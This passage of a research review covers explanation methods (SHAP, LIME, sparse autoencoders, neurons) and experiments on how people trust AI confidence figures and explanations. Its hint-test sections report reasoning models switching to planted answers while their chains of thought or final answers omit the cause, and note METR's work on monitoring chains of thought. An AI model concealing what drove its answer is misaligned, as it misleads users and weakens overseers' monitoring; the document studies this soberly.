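The researchers then measured how closely each tool's highlights matched the tag alone, on a scale where 1 means identical. Four tools scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the network that relied on the tag, but they also scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for a normal network that ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the tag. None of the tools reliably revealed the blur.

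A cue that nobody suspects is harder to detect. If an engineer looks only at X-rays without the tag, there is no tag for the tools to highlight. On such X-rays, three of the four tools did give different highlights for the faulty network and the normal one (a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39). But an engineer cannot tell from the difference what caused it, and one who has only the faulty network cannot make the comparison. The study also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier that relied on a planted cue. People clearly rejected it only when the researchers had warned them about such cues and given them TCAV, a tool that measures a model's reliance on a concept the user names.

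*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unsuspected cues after all, and proposes a way to compare tools on that task. In one encouraging case, LIME exposed the reliance of Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier on the word "Posting." It did so because the word was in the posts they examined, and any reader can see that it has nothing to do with religion. If a lending model relied on a branch code, a loan officer would find it harder to recognize the code as meaningless.

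### Tabular models

Nobody knows the true reasons for the predictions of a model already in use, so Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, compare attributions with the model's own behaviour. Metamorphic testing comes from software engineering, where testers who don't know the correct result can still check whether several results are consistent. For example, if an attribution gives one input a larger share than another, changing that input should move the prediction more. Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models to predict house prices in California and 85 to predict quality scores for red wine. They kept the models with an error within 15% of the best, which left 16 for house prices and 27 for wine. The table shows how often each expectation failed.

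| Expectation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top-ranked input moves the prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models have the same top input, changing it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top inputs, each responds more strongly to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
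| Changing an input with a share near zero makes little difference | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of changing the top two inputs are in proportion to their shares | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The rankings failed to meet the expectation in the first row for a fifth to a quarter of the wines, even though it is about the easiest one a ranking could meet. The failures in the third row come from few cases, because SHAP gave two models different top inputs only 10% to 12% of the time. In those cases, the difference matched the models' behaviour about as rarely as random shares would. This is evidence against the defence that SHAP's shares differ between models because the models use their inputs differently, at least for changes of the size that Spieker and colleagues tried.

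The failures in the last row are less damaging, because even exact Shapley values do not measure the effect of changing an input. Spieker and colleagues also caution that a failed expectation does not always mean the explainer is wrong.

The share of a prediction that SHAP assigns to a feature can also depend on how the data is stored. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a model on US census records to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. He kept the model the same but rounded the ages it received. With three equal bins, for instance, everyone under about 41 became 29. Rounding changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of the 120 people he examined. But for 45% to 94% of the 120, depending on the bins, the predicted class stayed the same while age's share changed by more than it normally does when SHAP is rerun.

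With the coarsest bins, the typical change was only 2.2 percentage points of probability, but this was 59 times the change from rerunning SHAP, because SHAP's own noise was tiny. The three highest-ranked inputs usually stayed the same. LIME's results changed by more than its own noise under only two of the six ways of rounding, partly because LIME was much noisier. Patel also proves that, for SHAP, hidden rounding is equivalent to explaining the same model with rounded data, so the new shares are still faithful. But a person who reads "your age added four points" cannot know that another reasonable way of storing ages would have given six.

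A developer can also deliberately build a biased model whose SHAP and LIME explanations look innocent.

### The hint test for written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It reads like an account of how the model reached its answer, and people often use it as one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) examined 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought and found that about 22% explicitly relied on it to explain what a model had done.

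The usual test plants a hint. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask again with an addition such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C", where C is wrong. They keep the cases in which the model switches to C and look for the hint in the reasoning:

$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning credits the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

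*CRoS* (2026) uses only questions the model answers correctly without the hint, so a switch to the wrong answer probably comes from the hint and not from a lack of knowledge. It also avoids multiple-choice questions, where a model can pick the hinted answer by chance.

Repeated sampling gives stronger evidence that hints cause the switches. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, asked three small models the same questions hundreds of times with and without a hint. If p is the probability of the suggested answer without the hint and p′ the probability with it, then on average

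$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} \approx \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \alpha,$$

where α depends on the source of the hint but hardly at all on p. In other words, a hint multiplies the odds by a roughly constant factor. If the factor were 3, a 25% chance would become 50% and a 50% chance would become 75%. A professor's hint had the largest effect, but one from "my dog" worked about as well as one from "my friend". In two of the models, hints still raised the odds when the prompt stated that the source was never right. The reasoning sometimes gave the cause openly, as in "I must trust the Dog's intuition".

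Turpin and colleagues used planted cues in this way in 2023. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), they found that models often changed their answers because of irrelevant features, such as the order of the options, and then gave logical-sounding reasons that didn't mention those features. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers improved these rates at first, but *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) notes that the gains soon levelled off.

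Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. He gave each model 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint. With the five kinds that add text to the question, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, classified the reasoning as crediting the hint in 70% of these cases. The rate ranged from 40% to 90% across models but varied little with model size.

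The kind of hint mattered more. The judge found that the model credited the hint in 79% of switches when it was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, and in 54% when it was presented as coming from the professor. The rate was lowest, at 36%, when the hint was presented as the model's own choice from an earlier conversation. Perhaps the model tends to comment on a claim of theft because it is so odd, while agreeing with an expert or with itself needs no comment.

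### Why the rates vary with the scorer

DeepSeek-R1's rate was 75% in this study and 39% in Chen's. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model may have changed in the meantime. The way of scoring may also have differed, and that alone can move the result a long way. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 switches three times:

- A search for tell-tale phrases such as "the professor suggested" gave an overall rate of 74%.
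- The same search, followed by a vote of three language models on the cases it had missed, gave 83%.
- Claude Sonnet 4 gave 70%.

(The first figure is uncertain, because the paper's own breakdown by kind of hint implies about 82%.)

The table compares two of these scorers for six of the models. The last column comes from a cruder keyword search of the final answers, which are what users normally read.

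| Model | Reasoning credits hint, by Claude | Reasoning credits hint, by search and vote | Answer mentions hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% | 0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 81% | 72% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% | 80% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% | 30% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models when scored by search and vote but seventh when scored by Claude. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as disclosure. If the reasoning notes that a professor favours C and then argues for C on other grounds, the search counts this as disclosure, but Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. For the professor's hint, 883 cases were counted as disclosure only by the search and vote, and two only by Claude. No people scored the cases, so there is no standard for judging which scorer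 is more accurate. A single published rate is therefore hard to interpret without its scoring method, and the lowest and highest rates for a model can support opposite conclusions.

The last column matters most to users, and its results are worse. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) found that words related to the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55% of cases, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32%, and in neither in 12%. The search counted common words such as "source" and "consistent", which may turn up in long reasoning anyway, so the 55% is probably too high. The low counts for answers are more reliable. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers that followed a hint contained any of the words. A short answer has little room for reasons, but the user would still see a confident conclusion with no sign of where it came from.

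### Unfaithful or incomplete

Some researchers think the hint test is too strict. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a network's computation is spread over many parts at once, so any account in sentences has to leave things out. On this view, reasoning that omits the hint is incomplete but not necessarily false. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. Letting models reason for longer also raised the share of chains of thought that mentioned the hint, to as much as 90% in some settings.

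The distinction is fair, and it matters to a developer who wants to know whether the rest of the reasoning is usable, but it helps the loan applicant much less. If a refusal letter listed three true reasons and left out the old debt, he would still not know what to correct, and he might well give up because the letter looked complete.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, examines whether a model's chain of thought contains enough information for developers to monitor the model, and reports experiments suggesting that it might. This is a lower requirement than explaining a particular decision, because an explanation has to include the reason for the decision, while a monitor can succeed by noticing one suspicious sentence among thousands.

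### Which steps mattered

Even when the deciding step is in the text, a reader has to find it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether that is possible. They gave mathematics problems to small Qwen models and measured each reasoning step by restarting the model from that point 50 times. If V is the share of restarts just before a step that end in the original answer, and Q is the share just after it, then the step's importance is

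$$A = Q - V.$$

In one solution to a geometry problem, the model twice stopped to look for a mistake, using nearly the same words each time. The first check had no effect on the answer it would reach. The second found a sign error, and the chance of reaching the answer it eventually gave rose from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they could be confident that it changed this chance by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of steps met this standard. They asked other language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text, and graded them with a single score that combined the share of picks that were correct with the share of consequential steps found. The best model without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the data.

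Training helped the judges, but mostly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5% of steps that trained judges ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong solutions, close to the limit that noise allows. In correct solutions, only 8% to 16% were, against a limit of about 72%. Wrong solutions may be easier because the model often makes up its answer in the last step, and a judge can learn to pick that step. The judges were all language models, so people might do better or worse.

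A step can have an importance of zero and still contribute to the answer. If a model always works out the same subtotal, restarting the model before that step changes nothing, even though the answer depends on the subtotal. The measure identifies the points where the outcome could still have changed, which are only some of what a reader might count as reasons.

Du and colleagues also combined their method with a hint, asking a small model for moral judgements on 100 stories with and without a suggestion that the writer was not in the wrong. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the suggestion to 15% with it, and the model agreed with the suggestion 95% of the time. In most responses given with the suggestion, it had in effect settled the answer before the reasoning began, so even a step that mentioned it did not change the answer.

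### Reasoning that the model needs

The case for trusting chains of thought as explanations is stronger on hard tasks. A model may be able to answer an easy question at once and write reasons that play no part in the answer. If it cannot reach the answer without writing down intermediate results, the text has to contain them. Du and colleagues cite earlier research which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, and their own results are consistent with this. Nearly every response to a hard competition problem had a consequential step, while responses to school mathematics problems had one less often.

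*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests whether a model uses its written reasoning by inserting an error into it and checking whether the rest follows from the error. If the model reaches the same answer anyway, it did not rely on that text. The study also links the role of the reasoning to task difficulty. But *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that such tests show only that a model uses its written reasoning, not that it uses nothing else or that the text contains everything relevant.

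The hint studies mostly use multiple-choice questions, many of which a model can answer without much written work, so the rates they report probably understate how faithful reasoning is on long problems. But some decisions about people, such as judging a loan application from a few facts in a file, are closer to the easy questions. If a language model refuses the applicant, its refusal could well be fixed before it writes any reasoning, and its stated reasons would then deserve the least trust.

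### Reading the network's internal values

Researchers also look for reasons in the values that a network computes internally. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites these values as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognizable thing, such as praise or a date. People usually name a feature after the texts that activate it, but this does not show that the feature affects the output.

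Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested SHAP's attributions by intervention. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, with an autoencoder of 32,768 features. They trained a small classifier to tell from the features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP and other methods to estimate how much each feature contributed to the classification. Then they changed features inside GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

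The attribution methods agreed with each other fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 on the more flexible of two classifiers. They agreed much less with the measured effects. SHAP's correlation with the size of the effects was below 0.3 for both classifiers, and its average shares showed no reliable relation to the direction of the effects. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right. However, part of the gap may arise because SHAP explained the small classifier while the interventions changed GPT-2, and the two may use the same features differently.

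The study also introduced known causes by adding a phrase with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleting the one emotional word from a review. SHAP identified the features changed by an added phrase fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79. For deletions its AUROC was 0.52, barely above chance, even though GPT-2's preference usually moved in the expected direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so no single one stands out. If this holds for other models, such explanations will tend to miss reasons that involve something absent, such as a missing record of repayment.

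Recent work suggests that the autoencoder may be less necessary than researchers had thought. They use it because the standard view is that a neuron, one of the network's basic units, mixes unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable on their own. He estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function if positive and negative activations are treated separately. In November, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

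If they are right, researchers can study the network's own units and avoid the errors that an autoencoder adds. But a readable neuron is not yet an explanation that a user could rely on. Researchers would have to show that switching the neuron off changes the output as one would expect from its label, and that someone unaware of a planted cause can find it among many thousands of neurons without raising as many false alarms as the image tools did. The explanation would also have to lead back to the facts of the case. A neuron that responds to unpaid debts might show the applicant that debt raised his score, but he would still need to learn that the debt was the one he had already cleared.

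## Experiments on people who see an AI's confidence

A misleading confidence figure can lower trust in a system only if people find out it is misleading. Researchers have therefore varied both the confidence an AI reports to the people working with it and how much those people learn about the right answers.

### Five confident errors in a betting game

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, simulated an AI that answers questions. Each participant saw 60 questions with the AI's answers and its confidence in each answer. For each one, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether they had won. The questions were about invented facts, so participants could not look up the answers and had to rely on the AI's stated confidence.

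On ordinary questions the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. A control group saw only ordinary questions. A second group saw ten of them, then five wrong answers with a confidence of 70% to 100%, then 45 more ordinary questions. The control group bet 7 cents on average and judged 89% of the answers correctly, while the second group bet 5 cents and judged 78% correctly. In an analysis of each person's bets before and after the errors, bets fell by 1.4 cents.

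A third group saw five right answers given with only 10% to 40% confidence. This underconfidence reduced their trust, as measured by their bets, much less than confident errors did. But their later earnings were almost as low, at 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 cents for the group that saw confident errors and 5.2 cents for the control group.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors. The table shows earnings from about question 19 onward, when the errors were over in every group.

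| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgements, up to question 40 | Correct judgements, after question 40 | Earnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 3.7¢ |
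| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 2.9¢ |

Chance could explain the effect of a single error, and bets fell no further after five. The recovery was partial. After question 40, the groups with five or more errors judged the AI's answers better than before, but their bets barely rose. (The table puts the five-error group at 86% to 90% correct, well above the 78% for the same group. The lower figure may include the misleading questions themselves.)

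Much of the lost income came from caution. Someone who bets b cents and is right with probability q gains b(2q − 1) cents on average. With bets of 5.3 cents and 90% correct judgements, the average gain is 4.2 cents. With the control group's bets of 6.8 cents, the same judgements would have earned 5.4 cents. Even the control group was cautious, since anyone who is right more than half the time earns the most on average by always betting the full 10 cents.

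Participants who were certain that an answer was wrong could also bet 10 cents. The bets therefore measure trust in the confidence figure, or in their own reading of it, more than trust in the AI's answers.

Dhuliawala and colleagues call the ordinary questions calibrated, but they mean only that confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Every ordinary answer above 55% confidence was right and every one below 45% was wrong, which gives an ECE of about 0.27. The AI's confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC of about 0.96. The control group learned to tell almost perfectly when this badly calibrated AI was right, and raised its bets as the game went on. The confident errors hardly changed the ECE, but they were the first exceptions to the rule that confident answers were right. The experiment is good evidence that visible, surprising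 errors reduce trust, but much weaker evidence that a high ECE does.

The loss of trust also spread to questions of a different type from those the AI had got confidently wrong. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.9 cents on questions of that type and by 0.5 cents on the other type.

### Learning to discount overconfidence

People can also learn to interpret misleading confidence figures. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that claim. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so looking harder did not help. The AI was right half the time, and over 50 trials participants could learn how its confidence related to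 its accuracy.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower when the AI was right) | 42% | 69% |

In the overconfident group, the share of wrong answers that people accepted fell from 62% to 19%. In the reversed group, 44% of people were non-learners, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they correctly judged no more than 60% of the last 20 answers.

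Their model of the learning has two parts. Let c be the AI's confidence and v the accuracy that a person expects at that confidence. Then

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The number b is baseline trust, which sets the accuracy that the person expects when the AI states 50%. The number w is sensitivity, or how much the person's expectation changes with the AI's confidence. Someone who took every figure at face value would have b = 0 and w = 1. After each answer, with g = 1 if it was right and g = 0 if it was wrong, both numbers change in proportion to the person's surprise, g − v:

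$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha\,(g-v), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(g-v)\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The learning rate α controls the size of the change. Participants started with an average b of 0.60 and w of 0.69. When the AI stated 90% confidence, where log(c/(1 − c)) is 2.20, the right side of the first equation was 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, so they expected the AI to be right about 89% of the time. Suppose the AI is wrong and α is 0.18. Then b falls by 0.18 × 0.89 = 0.16, and w falls by 0.16 × 2.20 = 0.35. This one error lowers the person's expected accuracy at 90% confidence from 89% to 76%.

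The table compares this with a right answer given at 10% confidence.

| | b | w | Expected accuracy at 10% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.60 | 0.69 | 29% | 65% | 89% |
| After a wrong answer at 90% | 0.44 | 0.34 | 43% | 61% | 76% |
| After a right answer at 10% | 0.73 | 0.41 | 46% | 67% | 84% |

Confident errors and unconfident right answers both make people pay less attention to the AI's confidence figure. But confident errors also lower baseline trust, while unconfident right answers raise it. This fits the betting game, where confident errors reduced bets more than unconfident right answers did.

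Real participants' learning rates varied. In the overconfident group, the fitted rate after an error was 0.46 for baseline trust and 0.05 for sensitivity to the AI's confidence. With these rates, a wrong answer given with 90% confidence lowers expected accuracy to 82% for answers at 90% confidence, and from 65% to 55% for answers at 50% confidence. People learned mainly that the AI was less accurate than it claimed, but they still correctly expected it to be more accurate when it was more confident. In the reversed group, people who learned changed their sensitivity quickly after errors (a rate of 0.50), while those who did not learn hardly changed it (0.015).

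The lasting damage in the betting game is compatible with the successful adaptation in the dots experiment. Judgements improved again in the betting game too, but the amount people would risk stayed low. Li and Steyvers paid a fixed cent per correct judgement, so their participants could not show the same caution. Their AI was also consistently overconfident from the start, whereas the one in the betting game changed without warning and then changed back.

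The dots experiment probably makes learning look easier than it usually is. Someone who knew how the AI's confidence worked could have judged 97% of its answers correctly. That implies an AUROC above 0.99, far higher than language models usually reach on factual questions.

### When nobody says which answers were right

In both of these experiments, people learned the correct answer after each response, but users of real systems often never do. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave no such feedback in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They had 126 people decide whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants chose a city, saw the AI's suggestion with its confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

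Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI recognized its overconfidence, and their trust ratings were no lower than those of people with the calibrated AI. However, they accepted wrong advice more often (41% versus 28%), and the AI's help raised their accuracy by 7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the calibrated AI. Most people also didn't notice when the AI was underconfident. Its underconfidence made people reject more correct advice and reduced the accuracy gain to 6.5 points.

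In a second experiment, another 126 people first worked through ten practice photographs. The researchers told them whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them the right answer after each photograph. This time 74% of the people with the overconfident AI recognized the problem. They rightly trusted its confidence figures less, but they also trusted its predictions less, although these were as accurate as before. They accepted less wrong advice than their counterparts in the first experiment (32% against 41%) but rejected more right advice (80% against 73%). Accuracy rose by 8 points, which is not reliably different from 7.

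Participants received the warning and the feedback together, so the experiment cannot show which of them lowered trust. It does show that knowing about a fault isn't enough to correct for it. People who hear that an AI is overconfident still have to work out by how much, and ten photographs gave them little evidence for judging that. The same information barely changed trust in the calibrated AI.

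*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people talked with an AI adviser over repeated conversations. When participants got no feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Participants adjusted only when they learned the correct answers. The paper suggests that much everyday use of AI may be like this, since people often ask about subjects they don't know well and never find out whether the answer was right.

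### When exaggeration helps

Overconfident advice can even improve people's decisions. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) gave people questions with two possible answers, such as which of two periods a painting came from. Participants marked their answer and their certainty on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. In the first round of data collection, they moved it only about half the time. The researchers trained a model to predict this behaviour and used it to work out how much to exaggerate the advice's confidence, without changing which answer the advice favoured. They then tested the exaggerated advice on new participants.

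In a test on people in the UK, participants' final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for photographs of cities when the AI's confidence was exaggerated. Results in the US were in the same direction on nearly all of the four tasks. Exaggeration probably helped because the advice was much more accurate than the participants. On paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time and participants on their own were right 64% of the time, so almost anything that made them take it more seriously would help. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the AI was right 70% of the time and people alone 65%, and overconfidence reduced the benefit of the advice. Exaggeration may help only people who are much less accurate than their adviser, although the two studies also differ in other ways.

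Dhuliawala and colleagues reply that these results do not contradict theirs, because Vodrahalli and colleagues did not study effects over time. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge this and say that people may adapt to an AI as they use it. Their participants knew that the advice was about 80% accurate but never learned whether a particular answer was right, so they could not find out when confident advice was wrong. The advice was also presented as an AI's but was the average of earlier participants' answers. Vodrahalli and colleagues write that exaggerated confidence can mislead users and that their method is not ready for practical use.

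Exaggeration may also help because people do not take probabilities at face value. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. A common formula for the perceived probability is

$$\pi(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

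With γ = 0.71, a value estimated for Americans, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% feels like 17%. To make people perceive 90%, a system would have to state about 97%.

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested a correction of this kind. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers and rated how likely they would be to approve each loan, with small bonuses and penalties that depended on whether the borrower repaid. Everyone saw 20 cases and learned the outcome of each. The forecasts were either uncalibrated or calibrated, with or without the correction for perception. Another version paired the corrected forecasts with random outcomes.

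Calibration cut the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 in the rain experiment and from 0.064 to 0.006 in the loan experiment, but it didn't change people's trust ratings or how closely their decisions followed the predictions. Adding the correction to the calibrated forecasts didn't change trust ratings either, but people's decisions then followed the predictions significantly more closely in both experiments.

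The result for trust is less surprising given that an average error of six to nine points is nearly impossible to notice in 20 cases, and that with only 30 or 35 people per version the experiments could detect only large differences. In the result for decisions, part of the stronger correlation may come from the correction pushing predictions towards 0% and 100%, because a wider spread of predictions can strengthen a correlation by itself. Spread is not the whole explanation, since the version with random outcomes had the same spread and a lower correlation. Following the predictions more closely also does not necessarily lead a loan officer to make better loans.

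### Confidence in words

Chatbots seldom state their confidence in an answer as a percentage, so users have to judge its reliability from the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions that GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a version of GPT-4o had answered. Participants read each answer with a short explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities that the models computed internally, which participants never saw.

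People who read the models' default explanations generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. They could also barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly did no better. The choice of questions may explain some of the overestimation, but it cannot explain the low AUROC. The researchers picked questions to cover all levels of model confidence evenly, and the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them, which is less than someone used to easier questions would expect.

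In a second set of tests, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations. Long versions typically had 64 to 115 words, short ones had 24 to 34, and the shortest were little more than "I am not sure that the answer is [B]". Longer texts made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (the AUROC was 0.54 for the long texts and 0.57 for the shortest). Wording strongly affected people's confidence, which was highest with "I am sure", lower with "I am somewhat sure", and lowest with "I am not sure".

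People therefore respond sensibly to expressions of doubt when the model's text contains them. To see what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which it already matched. For these responses, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation from existing data, though, and no participant used a model that consistently worded its answers this way. Over time, users might learn to rely on such wording or stop noticing it.

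Matched wording improved participants' estimates but not the accuracy of their own answers, because knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only people who have a better one or can find one. In the multiple-choice tests, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

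### A week with a scheduling tool

In the field study *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave 51 drivers for companies such as Uber and DoorDash a tool that recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. The estimates were averages of past earnings in the driver's city. Some drivers saw a single figure for the week, some a figure for each day, and some a range from a bad week to a good one. A fourth group saw the range with more cautious wording, which described what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average rather than what "you" would earn.

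Before the drivers had used the tool, trust was higher for the plain range than for the single weekly figure (4.2 against 3.3 on a five-point scale), although Chen and colleagues had expected ranges to reduce trust by drawing attention to possible errors. Cautious wording removed the range's advantage, lowering trust to 3.4. In daily surveys over the following week, drivers with the cautiously worded range trusted the tool least (2.8, against 3.5 for the plain range and 3.2 for the weekly figure). Yet they relied on it more than drivers with the weekly figure did (0.59 against 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1).

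Drivers also trusted the tool more on days when they felt they had earned at least as much as it had estimated. One driver lost trust because the low end of the range seemed impossibly low to him. Even a range that accurately accounts for bad weeks can look wrong to a driver who has not had one.

Only 33 of the 51 drivers finished the seven days, and more dropped out of some groups than others. The study counted a driver who skipped the next day's survey as no longer relying on the tool, so the reliance scores partly measure willingness to fill in surveys. Drivers who distrusted the tool may also have left some groups, which would raise the average trust of those who stayed. Each group had about a dozen people, so the finding that cautious wording lowers trust but keeps people using a tool is worth testing again before designers rely on it.

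### Comparing the designs

Changes in people's ratings often didn't match changes in their behaviour. If Li and colleagues had used only a survey in their first experiment, they would have found nothing wrong with the overconfident AI. A bet is a closer measure than a rating of trust in the sense of willingness to depend on something under risk. But bets of a few cents are a poor guide to what a doctor or a lender would do, because people are often more careful when they can lose more.

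People seem to trust an overconfident system less only if they get feedback or someone tells them about the fault. Feedback is not always enough, since Nizri and colleagues showed participants every outcome and found no change in trust, but their uncalibrated forecasts were only slightly off. In the dots experiment, the fault was easy to notice because the overconfident AI was almost always wrong when it stated 50% confidence.

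A simulated AI lets researchers change its confidence while keeping its accuracy the same, so any difference between groups must come from the confidence. With a real system, both usually change together. The drawback of simulation is that the confidence follows a simple rule and participants see little else, whereas a real answer also has a length, a tone and perhaps links to sources. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which examines how people question chatbots' answers in real conversations, notes that records of these conversations have the opposite weakness, since they contain what users write in reply but mostly not what they believe or do next.

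Loan officers get much worse feedback than the participants in the betting game. Defaults take months or years to appear, and an officer who refuses every applicant the model rates 92% likely to default never finds out that the figure is too high, so she has no reason to trust the model less.

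## Experiments and surveys on people who see explanations

An explanation could help the loan officer judge the model's score without waiting to see who defaults. If the explanation lists an old debt as the main reason, she can ask the applicant whether he has paid it. For this to help, people must use explanations to tell good outputs from bad ones, not just like having them.

### What people say

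Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies from 2017 to 2024. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.174 to 0.218. At that level, explainability and trust share only about 4% of their variance. The correlation is weak by the paper's own scale, on which moderate correlations start at 0.3, although Atf and Lewis call it moderate in the abstract.

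The narrow interval is for the average correlation, and individual studies differed much more. About 78% of the variation in their results comes from real differences between studies rather than chance. Based on the paper's reported variance, the true correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.37. This spread is unsurprising because the 90 studies covered subjects as different as interface design, algorithmic transparency and data governance. Sixty of them measured trust with questionnaires, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation.

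Atf and Lewis write that trust increases with explainability, but a correlation cannot show whether one causes the other. People who already like a system may rate it as both clear and trustworthy. Trust may also depend on who built the system. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna where residents used a tool that estimated their carbon footprints. The residents valued the detailed account of its calculations, but they trusted the tool mainly because they believed it was built by researchers, not a profit-seeking company.

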